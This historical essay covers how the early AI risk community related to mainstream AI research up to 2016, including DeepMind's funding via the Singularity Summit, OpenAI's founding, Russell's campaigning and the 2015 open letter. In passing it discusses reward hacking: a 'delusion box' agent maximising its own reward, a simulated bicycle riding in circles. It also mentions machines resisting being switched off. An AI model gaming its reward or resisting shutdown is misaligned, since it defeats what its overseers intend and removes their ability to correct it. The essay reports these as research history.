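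The ideas in this research were good. At the 2011 AGI conference, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box", a device that an agent can place between its senses and the world to choose what it perceives. They argued that an ordinary reinforcement learner would use the box to give itself a high reward and ignore everything outside. But they reasoned about idealised agents with unlimited computing power. Amodei and colleagues observed five years later that a delusion box can easily be attached to any reinforcement learning environment to test how an agent behaves. A student could have run that test in 2011, and could have cited the bicycle example as evidence that real learners behave this way.

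At the same conference, Daniel Dewey proposed agents that are uncertain about what is valuable. Such an agent considers many possible goals, weights each by its probability given the evidence, and picks the action that does best on average. For example, it might be 70% sure that its owner wants the papers on the floor tidied away, and 30% sure that the owner has arranged them on purpose. If tidying is worth 10 points in the first case and −50 in the second, the average is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, so the agent leaves the papers alone. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates those probabilities from behaviour, so Dewey's proposal would have fitted well with Ng and Russell's algorithms. A paper that combined them would have had both the algorithm and the experiment that ML reviewers expected.

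Armstrong asked for help in 2012, eighteen years after Weld and Etzioni formalized a narrower version of the same problem.

Mainstream AI was also sometimes open to people with unusual motives. In 2005, AAAI held a symposium on machine ethics, where Michael Anderson, Susan Anderson and Chris Armen presented programs based on two ethical theories. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) cites their paper.

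### Publishable without making the risk legible

ICML alone accepted relevant papers in 1998, 1999, 2000 and 2012, so reviewers would not have turned safety research away. Defenders of the early community can still make a stronger argument, that these papers had little to do with the systems people worry about and would not have worried anyone who read them.

They are half right on the first point. Most of the techniques are suited only to small, fully specified environments, though developing them may have been useful training for the researchers. The problems remain much more relevant than the solutions. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe matched three of the five problems to real uses of AI, but they also found that the technical definitions leave out important features of the real cases.

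Randløv and Alstrøm noticed that their program was riding its simulated bicycle in circles, found a better reward, and got the bicycle to its goal. The abstract of their paper doesn't mention the circling. A reader would have learned to be careful when shaping rewards. To expect a catastrophe, the reader would also have to believe that future systems will be able to hide such behaviour, stop people from correcting it, or do terrible damage before anyone notices, and nobody could show any of that with a simulated bicycle.

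Amodei and colleagues give the defenders some support. They thought that side effects were much more likely in complex environments and that an agent might need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way. They suggested this might explain why researchers had studied these problems so little. They also conceded that people could often correct such faults in the simple systems of 2016 without much harm. If so, this was even more true of the systems of 2008.

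An ML researcher in 2008 could have recognised reward hacking as a real problem without believing that it threatened humanity. That would have been enough to start a thesis, but not to make the researcher care about the larger risk. Ng helped to write two of the most relevant early papers and later became one of the best-known sceptics about AI risk.

Ng's academic descendants are better evidence for the critics. Ng supervised Abbeel's doctorate, and Abbeel supervised that of John Schulman, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with five others. Critics have this kind of descent in mind when they say that talent compounds. But nobody from the early community had arranged it, and *Concrete Problems* appeared sixteen years after Ng and Russell's paper.

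Amodei and colleagues connected smaller safety problems to the problem of superintelligence by playing superintelligence down. They gave it only a few sentences and wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". The early community had generally started with superintelligence and worked backwards.

Somebody could have written a shorter version of their paper in 2008. More than 40 of its 170 references already existed, as did the work on the bicycle, the shaping theorem and spam filters, which it leaves out. The author would have needed to know both literatures, and hardly anyone did. The reception of Weld and Etzioni's paper suggests that such a survey would not have got far by itself. They were established researchers who published at AAAI's own conference and explicitly asked their colleagues to join in, yet Pynadath and Tambe's reply came seven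 years later. Someone would have needed to follow up the survey by writing to the people it cited and helping them find students, and the early community could have afforded to pay one person to do that.

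## The founding of DeepMind and the risk of speeding up AI

The early AI risk community once gave AI researchers substantial help, which they used to build more powerful AI. The founders of DeepMind found their first big investor through the 2010 Singularity Summit. DeepMind became one of the world's leading AI laboratories, and within five years its progress had helped to provoke the founding of another, OpenAI. This is probably the clearest example before 2014 of the community's contacts changing what AI researchers did, so critics who wish the community had talked to more of them have to address it.

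### The 2010 Summit and the first investment

Demis Hassabis, a chess prodigy, founded a video game studio, Elixir, which folded soon after its most ambitious game disappointed players. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience and decided to build AGI. Shane Legg also wanted to build AGI, and he already knew the people who talked about it. Richard Ngo, who later worked at DeepMind, describes Legg in *What just happened?* (2026) as an early LessWrong user who had given talks warning about the risks of AGI. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was more interested in immediate uses of technology, such as better pagers for nurses.

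Sebastian Mallaby tells the story in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis that its publisher, Penguin Random House, says drew on "unprecedented access". According to *Book Review*, a review on the blog Millicosm, Legg brought Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced Legg and Hassabis to Thiel, the Singularity Institute's donor.

Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel. According to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), which retells an account in The New York Times, he knew that Thiel loved chess and planned to use it to get his interest. At a party at Thiel's home, he talked about how the bishop and the knight have the same value but very different strengths. Thiel agreed to see all three founders the next day, and later invested about $2.25 million. Hassabis said in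 2017 that Thiel had decided within the first meeting, though he had never invested outside the United States and needed persuading that London was a sensible place for the company.

Yudkowsky doesn't appear in the chess story, but the journalist Hagey (2025) gives him a central part in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*. She writes that he inspired one of DeepMind's founders, influenced Thiel's early AI investments, and introduced the company to Thiel. Mallaby includes the introduction but explains the investment differently. According to *Book review*, a review on LessWrong, Mallaby thinks Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind partly because backing it was so contrarian. In a later interview summarised by Shortform (2026), Mallaby also credited Luke Nosek, Thiel's partner at the investment firm Founders Fund, with championing the deal.

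These accounts can all be true. An introduction got Hassabis the meeting, chess made him memorable, and an enthusiastic partner pushed the deal along. But much of the evidence comes from Hassabis. Mallaby talked with him for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, and people tend to remember their own preparation better than favours from others. Yudkowsky's introduction may therefore have mattered more than the chess story suggests.

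Thiel put about nine times as much into DeepMind as he gave the institute in the year to early 2011. The comparison is a little unfair, since an investment can make money and a donation can't, but it suggests that building AGI was easier to finance than work on its risks.

Jaan Tallinn played a smaller part in DeepMind than people often assume. He says he did not invest in the first round. His fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. If the fund still held that stake when Google bought DeepMind for a reported $500 million or more, it was worth at least $5 million, nearly three times what FHI and MIRI together spent in 2014. Tallinn has said his general policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety.

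### From DeepMind to OpenAI

By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind. LessWrong's *Book review* attributes this to the cost and to AI having become too mainstream. The second reason is odd, because Krueger remembers deep learning as a fringe topic then, but an investor who likes unpopular ideas may lose interest early. Hassabis was soon spending half his time looking for money in California, which he hated.

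Elon Musk, who owned a small stake in DeepMind, bragged about it to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. This may have prompted Google to bid. Musk tried to buy the company himself, and Facebook offered more than Google did. Hassabis turned Facebook down after he found that Mark Zuckerberg didn't see AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. He chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

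A profile in The Economist's magazine 1843 suggested that DeepMind could have remained independent instead of selling, according to 9to5Google. Mallaby writes that Hassabis had little appetite left for independence because it meant more fundraising. The 1843 profile also took the terms of the sale seriously as a safeguard. According to Futurism, it said that the review boards Hassabis had obtained might keep AGI in his team's hands and stop it from becoming just another Google technology. Mallaby wrote later and could describe what happened to the oversight plan.

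At one of the oversight meetings, held at SpaceX, Musk and another investor, Reid Hoffman, heard DeepMind's plans and then, in Mallaby's words, "used what they had heard to double-cross him". In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, with Hoffman among its backers. Mallaby writes that believers in a single, careful AGI project saw this as "the Fall".

Mallaby's explanation of OpenAI's founding relies heavily on Musk, who was still bitter about losing DeepMind to Google and didn't trust Google with the technology. Hagey pays more attention to Thiel and Altman. Thiel's complaint that technology had stagnated encouraged Altman, who was running the start-up incubator Y Combinator, to back harder technologies, including AI. Their conversations about DeepMind's progress then contributed to the idea for OpenAI. Musk and Altman could easily have had different reasons, and in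 both accounts OpenAI's founders were reacting to DeepMind.

On 3 February 2023, Altman tweeted that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). He said that Yudkowsky had interested "many of us" in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

Yudkowsky was by then warning the public that companies like Altman's might get everyone killed, so the compliment was also a dig. It is hard to believe that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else, because Hinton's students, who built AlexNet, surely did more. But Altman's claim about DeepMind agrees with what Hagey and Mallaby found, and Altman was well placed to know why he and his colleagues started OpenAI.

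### How a warning can encourage people to build AI

Listeners may take away only the exciting half of the message, or they may accept all of it and still decide to build AI.

At the 2007 Summit, Thiel explained an investor's reason for doing so. According to Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* (2017), he argued that the only real choice was to bet on the singularity succeeding wildly rather than on humanity being doomed. This makes sense as investment advice, because an investor who bet on everyone dying could not collect if it happened.

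A hypothetical example shows how warning an investor about AGI could make investing more attractive. Suppose an investor thinks an AGI company has a 1% chance of success, and that success would return $100 for every dollar invested. The expected return is 0.01 × 100 = $1, so the investor would only break even and stays out. Someone then persuades the investor that AGI is more feasible, which raises the chance to 10% and the expected return to $10. The same person also explains the danger, and the investor accepts that half of all successes would end in a catastrophe that makes money worthless. The expected return falls to 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = $5, which is still five times what it was at the start. It would fall back to $1 only if the investor thought 90% of successes would end in catastrophe.

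This calculation leaves out the investor's own death, which most people would count as a loss. But staying out doesn't save anyone if the catastrophe is just as likely either way. So the argument for investing works only if one person's money doesn't change the odds. An investor who provides a company's first $2.25 million should be less sure of that than someone who buys a few shares in Google.

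Thiel and Yudkowsky talked about saving the world on a panel at the 2009 Summit. The New Atlantis reported that once Thiel had found out about the singularity, it seemed natural to him to support it. Yudkowsky said that once he realised there was a problem, it never occurred to him not to save the world. Sharing a stage did not mean they wanted the same thing. One of DeepMind's early investors described the company's aim as "finding God's algorithm", according to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*. A lecture about the difficulty of controlling AI would probably not have put that investor off.

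Founders who fear AI can take its danger as a reason to build it, because the danger makes it seem more important who controls the technology. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", but that he shared its assumption that safe AI had the best chance if a single project stayed ahead of everyone else. He imagined a group of elite scientists working on it in a secluded research centre. Anyone who believes this, and trusts himself more than his rivals, has a duty to build AI first. Musk reached a similar conclusion about Google and helped to found OpenAI.

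Other people just want to know whether it can be done. When Bostrom asked Hinton why he did his research if he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". McAllester, who hoped to bring about an AI chain reaction himself, had shown the same attitude to the Singularity Institute in 2009.

### Which outreach carries the most risk

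Outreach to investors and founders carries the most risk of speeding up AI, because they can quickly turn a belief into a company. Thiel, for example, met Hassabis at a party and saw Hassabis's co-founders the next day. Strong claims about AI are the most likely to interest investors and founders, but also the most likely to backfire by leading them to start a company.

A technical paper on safe behaviour can leave out the exciting claim that AGI may come soon. Moldovan and Abbeel's 2012 paper on safe exploration, for example, gave no reason to expect AGI soon, and its typical reader was a researcher or student with no fortune to invest. If outreach before 2014 had consisted mainly of such papers, and people had discussed the larger worry only later, with colleagues they already worked with, it would probably have sped up AI very little.

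The Singularity Institute's staff worried about publishing useful research but were not careful enough about a greater risk, their conference, where the founders of an AGI company could meet the billionaire Peter Thiel. They could hardly have predicted what DeepMind would become, but Thiel had explained his investment thesis at the conference three years before he met the founders there.

Technical safety research can speed up AI too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Knox and Stone's TAMER anticipated, began partly as safety research and became an important part of training commercial chatbots. In *What just happened?*, Ngo cites an OpenAI experiment in which people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than 100 times its size that had learned only from examples. Hassabis said of DeepMind's own early chatbot, "You needed RLHF to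 build a real chatbot."

Christiano, one of the method's developers, disagrees about its importance. He thinks ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in 2022, would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on good example conversations. The experiment that Ngo cites is evidence against this, but it measured which answers people preferred, and ChatGPT might have become popular even with somewhat worse answers.

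Such a case was much less likely before 2014. TAMER, published in 2009, did not lead to a chatbot boom because there was no language model worth training with its method. The method became commercially important only once there were powerful models to apply it to.

People are a greater risk than papers because they can change jobs. Dario Amodei was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and later led OpenAI's work scaling up its language models to GPT-2 and GPT-3. One of his arguments was that safety research needed a model good enough to discuss human values with. Legg is an even more awkward example for the critics. He was a technically able researcher who understood the risk, the kind of person that outreach in 2008 would have aimed to produce, and he co-founded an AGI company. If outreach had won over ten more people like him, some of them might have done the same.

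### Whether DeepMind would have found the money anyway

Defenders of the Summit can reply that ambitious founders usually find investors somewhere. Tallinn has made this argument about Anthropic, an AI company he helped fund, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021. He thinks its founders would have raised the same amount from ordinary venture capitalists, because prominent AI researchers had no trouble getting money.

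That is plausible for 2021, when Anthropic's founders had already built GPT-3. In 2010 Hassabis had a failed game studio and a doctorate in neuroscience. He told Fortune (2026) that planning for success at the time "seems crazy, because nothing was working", and that he had expected DeepMind to have the field to itself for four or five years. This was a good guess, since OpenAI appeared about five years later. He evidently thought few people would try to build AGI, and investors had little reason to be more excited about it than researchers were. Mallaby, in the interview that Shortform summarises, also recalls that most people then considered AI a dead end.

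Hassabis spent a year preparing for one meeting, which suggests that he had few other investors in mind. Even after AlexNet, with Thiel already backing him, he struggled to raise enough money to stay independent. Millicosm's *Book Review* adds that nobody could expect London's venture capitalists to help. So it is unlikely that somebody else would have made the same investment in 2010.

Somebody would probably have hired or funded the founders by 2013 or 2014 anyway, when large companies were competing for people who understood neural networks. The Summit may therefore have brought DeepMind forward by about three years, but it sped up AI as a whole much less. Hinton's team built AlexNet without DeepMind's help, and AlexNet's success would have drawn Google and Facebook into deep learning regardless. DeepMind's own contribution, combining neural networks with reinforcement learning, might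 have come later or from a university.

It is harder to say what would have happened to OpenAI. Musk and Altman were responding to a powerful AGI laboratory inside Google, and Google might not have had one in 2015 without DeepMind.

The general version of this reply, that someone else would do it anyway, is also weak because three laboratories can't all excuse themselves by pointing to the other two. Ngo points out that when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, its most likely competitors were also companies whose researchers worried about safety and justified their work in the same way.

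### Whether worried founders made AI safer

The other common defence is that the Summit did help to create DeepMind, and that this was good. On this view, somebody was going to build advanced AI, and it was better for people who take the risk seriously to do it than for a bank or an advertising company that had never thought about it.

DeepMind offers some support for this. Legg founded a technical safety team there at a time when very few companies would have paid for one. But he also founded a team to work directly on AGI, which some of his colleagues nicknamed the "danger team". Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018, recalls that both teams struggled to recruit because they took AGI more seriously than the rest of the company did. The safety team mostly hired people without a traditional ML background. So even at a laboratory with a worried co-founder, some years after deep learning had taken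 off, it was hard to interest ML researchers in the long-term problem. Ngo also had the impression that Legg had been sidelined and that Hassabis held almost all the executive power.

Attempts to restrain the laboratories have been less successful. DeepMind's oversight committee no longer exists, and Google has absorbed the company. A review in The Wire of Mallaby's book describes a series of failed governance experiments, including OpenAI's non-profit board. Hassabis now worries about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and wants regulation that can keep up with them, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

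The release of ChatGPT shows that concern about risk can fail to slow companies down. Anthropic had a similar chatbot, and Ngo credits the company for holding it back. According to LessWrong's *Book review*, OpenAI then rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its chatbot. Both companies had presented themselves as safer alternatives to existing laboratories, but each new laboratory founded out of distrust for the others added another competitor. Hassabis told Mallaby "This is wartime" a few months after ChatGPT's release.

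None of this proves that the world would have been safer without DeepMind. If Facebook or some other company had taken the lead instead, it might have employed no safety researchers. Ngo harshly criticizes all three laboratories, but he still thinks Anthropic's early research on the inner workings of neural networks was valuable, and he says he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. Worried founders do seem to have increased the amount of safety research, but the stronger claim, that they would be more careful than their competitors when it mattered, has not held up well.

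### Whether earlier progress would have left more time for safety

One reply is that speeding up AI in the 2000s might have helped safety. If researchers had taken neural networks seriously earlier, they would have run them on weaker computers, and the networks would have improved more slowly. Safety researchers would have had extra years to study systems that misbehaved in familiar ways but were too limited to do much harm.

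The argument rests on what people in the field call an overhang. When researchers discover a good method late, they can immediately run it on all the computing power that has become available in the meantime, and its abilities jump. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two years, a method that arrives six years late starts on machines eight times as powerful. Yudkowsky discussed this possibility in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, so the early community knew about it. Christiano later made a related argument about AI agents, comparing a lack of early investment to "dry tinder" because progress would be faster once people noticed the opportunity.

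Ngo thinks that people have used the overhang argument far too freely. In the most basic model of progress, starting earlier means getting further by any given date. The overhang argument works only if something else, such as the supply of chips, holds progress back. Safety researchers have found reasons to speed up methods, investment and public understanding, each time assuming that some other bottleneck would remain. Altman told Ngo and others that faster progress on methods would reduce the overhang, then planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. Money has also limited progress less than people expected. Ngo cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

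DeepMind's early history mostly supports Ngo. DeepMind showed its Atari system in December 2013, Google bought the company the following month, and OpenAI launched within two years. Success quickly attracted money, which paid for more computing power. If neural networks had played Atari in 2006, this investment might have started several years sooner.

But hardware limited AI more in the 2000s than it does now. AlexNet ran on graphics chips designed for video games, and sums like Thiel's $2.25 million would not have sped up the development of those chips much. Earlier enthusiasm for neural networks might therefore have produced a few more years of small, clumsy systems, which would have been useful for studying reward hacking. The case against outreach is also weaker if hardware was holding AI back in 2008, because a few extra researchers could not have sped it up much. Any harm they did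 has to be weighed against the benefit of the safety researchers whom the same outreach would have brought in. If AI was instead held back by a shortage of good ideas, the new researchers could have done more for safety but also more to speed up AI.

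## What changed between 2013 and 2016

In 2013 David Krueger joined Yoshua Bengio's group at the University of Montreal to study deep learning, largely because he was worried about human extinction. Bengio was a pioneer of deep learning, and Krueger considered the university about the best place in the world to study it. He thought the experts might have good reasons not to worry, might be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or might not have thought much about the risk. Most had not thought much about it, though a few were looking forward to humanity being replaced.

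One evening over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen once AI became superhuman. Krueger answered that it would eat the earth, and that after that it was hard to predict. Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He explained that such an AI would probably try to colonise the universe and would have better uses for the matter people are made of, but this doesn't seem to have persuaded them. Although he was a trained member of the group and was talking to friends, he began with the most alarming conclusion. It would have been easier to start with an example such as a program that rides its bicycle in circles.

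He remembers few other conversations like this before Bostrom published a book about AI risk in 2014 and newspapers covered it. Bengio thought people were worried because they had read too much science fiction. He went on Radio Canada to play the danger down, then sent the programme to his group's mailing list with an article criticising a new open letter on AI safety. Krueger objected straight away, and 66 replies followed, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

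In his first email, Krueger complained that the research agenda published with the letter lacked urgency, probably on purpose, to win wider support. But he also quoted its passage on machines that resist being switched off, and told the group that the study of such risks was becoming a reputable field. He pointed them to Kruel's interviews for other researchers' opinions, having recognised the names of Wasserman, Littman, Schmidhuber and Legg there. So the emails that had embarrassed LessWrong in 2011 eventually reached one of the leading deep learning groups, because a member passed them on.

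Krueger thought the arguments he heard were weak. Bengio, for example, pointed out that whales have bigger brains than people and aren't superintelligent. Krueger took part in the debate, so he isn't a neutral judge of it, but he credits Bengio with moving fairly quickly from calling the worry nonsense to calling it a valid concern that a few people should probably work on.

By 2016 the mockery had mostly stopped. When strangers at conferences asked Krueger what he did, he would say he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would tell him that was cool and that they worked on computer vision. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult, politely avoiding hearing about his beliefs. Ng compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Few of these people had accepted the argument, but they no longer minded if a colleague worked on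 it, which makes a big difference to a student choosing a thesis topic. Krueger was starting a doctorate at about this time.

### Russell speaks out

Russell had tried to interest the field much earlier. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture", which left him with the impression that most AI researchers did not want to focus on the long-term effects of major advances, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014).

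His panel at IJCAI in Beijing in August 2013 went differently. Russell (2013), in his opening slides, *The Future of AI*, called success in AI potentially the biggest event in human history, and said it might also be the last. Bryson (2013), a panellist, recalls in her blog post *IJCAI 2013 Panel* that several speakers had worried about turnout, because it was a Friday, no more papers followed, and people might have gone to see Beijing. But the hall was completely full, fuller than for many of the plenary talks. The panel argued about whether humanity ever faces threats to its existence. Thrun was extremely optimistic. When an audience member asked what exactly the panel recommended, Russell seems to have wanted AI researchers to organise themselves as biologists had over biological weapons, and to do better than the physicists had.

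Russell raised much the same question at a workshop and, about fifteen years later, on a panel at a big conference in 2013, but only the panel drew a crowd. This comparison is about as close to an experiment as the history offers, although more than the date had changed. By 2013 Russell's textbook had made him famous in the field, and conference panels draw crowds more easily than workshops do. A full hall also shows only that people were curious. Still, the panel took place a year before Bostrom's book came out, so the book can't have created the interest.

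Six months later, Russell gave GiveWell several reasons why so few AI researchers studied the long-term risks:

- The subject had belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the AI community, usually people without strong technical credentials, so it didn't look serious.
- Researchers heard talk of risk as an attack on their field by people who feared technology.
- Time spent on distant risks was time taken from their current projects.
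- The field was large and fragmented, with no single body to set standards.

Russell thought the main obstacle was that researchers had no technical framework to work in. He suggested sending about a dozen of them on a retreat for a week or two. He expected that they would then need a few years to publish a framework and get some useful results before government funders were likely to pay for a programme. This plan did not require deep learning. But Russell also said that the case for putting the subject off was weaker than it had been five to ten years before (2004 to 2009).

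The deep learning researchers around Krueger dismissed Russell as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the older tradition of logic and hand-written rules. The label was unfair, since he had published with Ng on learning from rewards, but it limited his effectiveness as a messenger. Reporters who wanted an expert on the new systems went to Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and all three played down the danger. Their approach had been unpopular for decades and had only recently begun to succeed.

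In spring 2014 Russell reached a much larger audience by writing a newspaper article with three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, though most people read it as a warning from Hawking. They argued that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it, and its long-term effects on whether anyone can control it. They also pointed readers to four institutes, including MIRI and FHI.

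### From *Superintelligence* to the first grants

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published that summer, argues that AI could go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and could become a very powerful agent with goals that don't suit us. It is a dry book by a philosopher, but it sold well. Bill Gates supplied a quotation for the back cover. In October Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon".

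The reception surprised Karnofsky. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalls skimming the book before it came out and finding its message very similar to what MIRI had been saying for years without much success, though clearer and more careful. He would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Many did pan it, but he didn't find their criticisms compelling, and friends who worked in ML told him that many of its points were new to their colleagues. This reflects badly on the early community, which had published these arguments for about a decade without reaching those researchers.

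Krueger remembers the book's effect less favorably. He says virtually all AI researchers were annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation in the press, and engaged with the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. Still, annoyed researchers who wrote about the subject at length had at least thought about it. Publicity had other drawbacks too. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* concedes that efforts to raise the profile of these risks had contributed to inaccurate stories in the media, which might encourage bad regulation.

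The next step was a private meeting. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new volunteer-run organisation in Boston led by Tegmark and co-founded by Tallinn, held its first conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) describes a gathering of leading AI builders from universities and companies, and experts in economics, law and ethics. The purpose was to find promising research directions. There were no reporters, and nobody could repeat what a speaker had said without permission. The Singularity Summits had been public shows, where researchers had little reason to say that they doubted the whole subject, or to admit that they were worried.

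An open letter followed on 11 January. CSER, a Cambridge centre that Tallinn had also helped to found, counted more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories (*Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015). They included Dietterich (then president of AAAI), Horvitz, Norvig, Yudkowsky and all three founders of DeepMind. There were hundreds of signatories by the next day, according to *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015).

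The letter called for more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", and said that they must do what we want them to do. Hardly anyone could disagree with that. The longer document attached to it went further, discussing an intelligence explosion and quoting the AAAI panel's opinion, by then more than five years old, that more research on verifying complex systems would be valuable.

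GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) lists many of the people who signed the letter. At least five had sat on the AAAI panel: Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich, Etzioni and Mitchell. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio also signed, although all three were telling reporters not to worry and Bengio sent his students an article criticising the letter.

Mitchell's signature shows that a researcher could sign the letter in good conscience without considering advanced AI a near-term concern. Eleven months earlier, in GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), he said that advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years, and that computer viruses and privacy were more serious. But he also thought it would make sense for researchers to think "at least a little bit" about the issue of advanced AI.

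GiveWell's staff weren't sure how many signatories of the January 2015 letter meant to say that losing control of AI was a problem worth researching. They saw reason for concern if the signatories did mean it, and also if they didn't, since well-placed experts would then have signed without looking closely. This reasoning is a little suspicious because both answers support the same conclusion. The letter is better evidence that the subject had become more respectable. A young researcher who raised it before the letter risked looking silly, but afterwards could point out that the president of AAAI had signed.

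Within days, Musk gave FLI $10 million for research, about five times the combined annual budgets of MIRI and FHI by GiveWell's figures. The call for proposals covered computer science, law, economics and education. The computer science topics were how to prove that a system has the properties its designer specified, how to make sure those were the right properties, how to keep attackers out, and how to keep people in control once the system is running. FLI also invited proposals for summer schools for AI graduate students.

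About 300 teams applied, asking for roughly $100 million. The response delighted FLI, which had given short notice and thought the topic unusual. It would have surprised Dietterich less, since he had said in GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) that AI researchers already regarded safety research as legitimate, that funding agencies cared more about improving what AI could do, and that grants would probably get academics interested. But he saw little evidence for an intelligence explosion.

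Academics are good at describing their existing work in the terms of a new grant programme, so 300 applications don't show that 300 people had changed their minds. But research fields normally grow this way. Russell and Manuela Veloso, a roboticist who had been president of AAAI in early 2014, each received one of the grants (Krakovna, 2015, *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*).

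Progress after that was slower than one would have expected from the headlines. In August 2015 GiveWell's staff still found that researchers with substantial expertise in ML gave AI safety work very little attention. OpenAI launched that December, citing safety as one of its reasons. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, made AI safety a focus area. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared the same year, and a leading ML conference held its first workshop on AI safety.

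### Why opinion moved

Selman, who co-chaired the 2009 AAAI panel, observed in his slides on the intelligence explosion that about five years after the panel, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. He listed several causes, the main one being that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years.

Selman explained that object recognition mattered so much because AI researchers had spent decades developing methods for planning, search, reasoning and reinforcement learning, mostly assuming that something else would tell the program what was in front of it. Nothing could do that well. Even Stanley, the self-driving car that Thrun's team built in 2005, drove "blind", as he put it. Once a neural network could recognise objects, researchers could connect it to the methods they already had. A better photograph classifier therefore suggested rapid progress across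 most of AI, at least to people who knew about those methods.

This explains why researchers began to think that powerful AI was coming, but not why they would worry about controlling it. Selman himself reported no consensus on what to do. Working systems made researchers ready to listen to concerns about control, but someone still had to raise them. Krueger's labmates are the best test of this. They saw neural networks working earlier and more closely than almost anyone, yet in 2013 most of them hadn't thought about the issue. They started arguing about it only after the book and the newspaper stories.

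When GiveWell's staff began to look into AI risk in January 2014, they wanted to know why mainstream computer scientists had not engaged with the arguments. Karnofsky had assumed for years that the experts had good objections but weren't bothering to write them down. He began to doubt this in 2013, after he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested or afraid of looking unserious, but didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk. GiveWell's staff talked to senior researchers, read the responses to Bostrom's book and attended the Puerto Rico conference. By early 2015 Karnofsky had concluded that the unwritten objections did not exist, and that no academic field could claim expertise on the subject because it didn't belong naturally to any branch of computer science.

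The investigation was informal. GiveWell published notes on only three of its conversations with professors, and much of Karnofsky's evidence came from friends of friends. He still deserves some trust on this point because he had publicly argued the opposite in 2012 and had to take it back.

If Karnofsky was right, the critics have a better case than the AAAI panel suggests. Strong objections would have defeated outreach in any year, but embarrassment is easier to overcome. People stay quiet on an embarrassing subject partly because everyone else does, and a few respected colleagues can change that. But Karnofsky was describing people he met after AlexNet. In 2008 researchers had one concrete reason to ignore the risk. AI progress had been slow and rather disappointing, and neither a letter nor a conference could have changed that.

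### Five ingredients and when they were available

By 2016 the field had five things that were missing or only partly in place when the early community started: systems that worked well enough to make powerful AI believable, a respected insider willing to speak in public, a book that people had heard of, research funding, and problems stated in ML terms. The table shows how much of each existed at the three dates when outreach could have begun.

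| Ingredient | Around 2000 | 2008 | Late 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working systems | No | No | Yes, but only just |
| Respected insider | Russell, with few listeners | Russell, not yet campaigning | Russell, a year before he spoke out |
| Well-known book | No | No, only Yudkowsky's chapter | No, but Bostrom was writing one |
| Money for research | Hardly any | Enough for a few students | Enough for a few more |
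| Problems in ML terms | A few scattered papers | More papers, no list | More again, still no list |

The columns for 2000 and 2008 are similar. The first row changes in late 2012, and most of the others change within four years. That pattern fits Selman's explanation, but it would also appear if the people who supplied the other ingredients had simply taken that long. For example, Bostrom's book was already late, and AlexNet can't have much influenced his decision to write it.

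### What effort could have supplied

The early community could not have supplied working systems. Selman pointed out that the core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, and that they had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. No charity could have bought that in 2008, and one that tried would have been doing capabilities research. Small programs that misbehaved existed, as in the bicycle example, and a student could have studied them, but they wouldn't have persuaded a professor that powerful AI was coming.

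Somebody could have written a book like *Superintelligence* earlier, but AI researchers would probably have responded by reassuring the public. Most of the book's arguments were available by 2008, and many people in the early community liked to write. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005, found a large audience and helped to prompt the AAAI panel, which proposed reassuring the public. Bengio first responded to *Superintelligence* the same way, but by then Krueger was in his laboratory to argue with him, and the neural networks there were starting to work. An earlier book might have done better than Kurzweil's, which was mainly enthusiastic, if it had argued more carefully.

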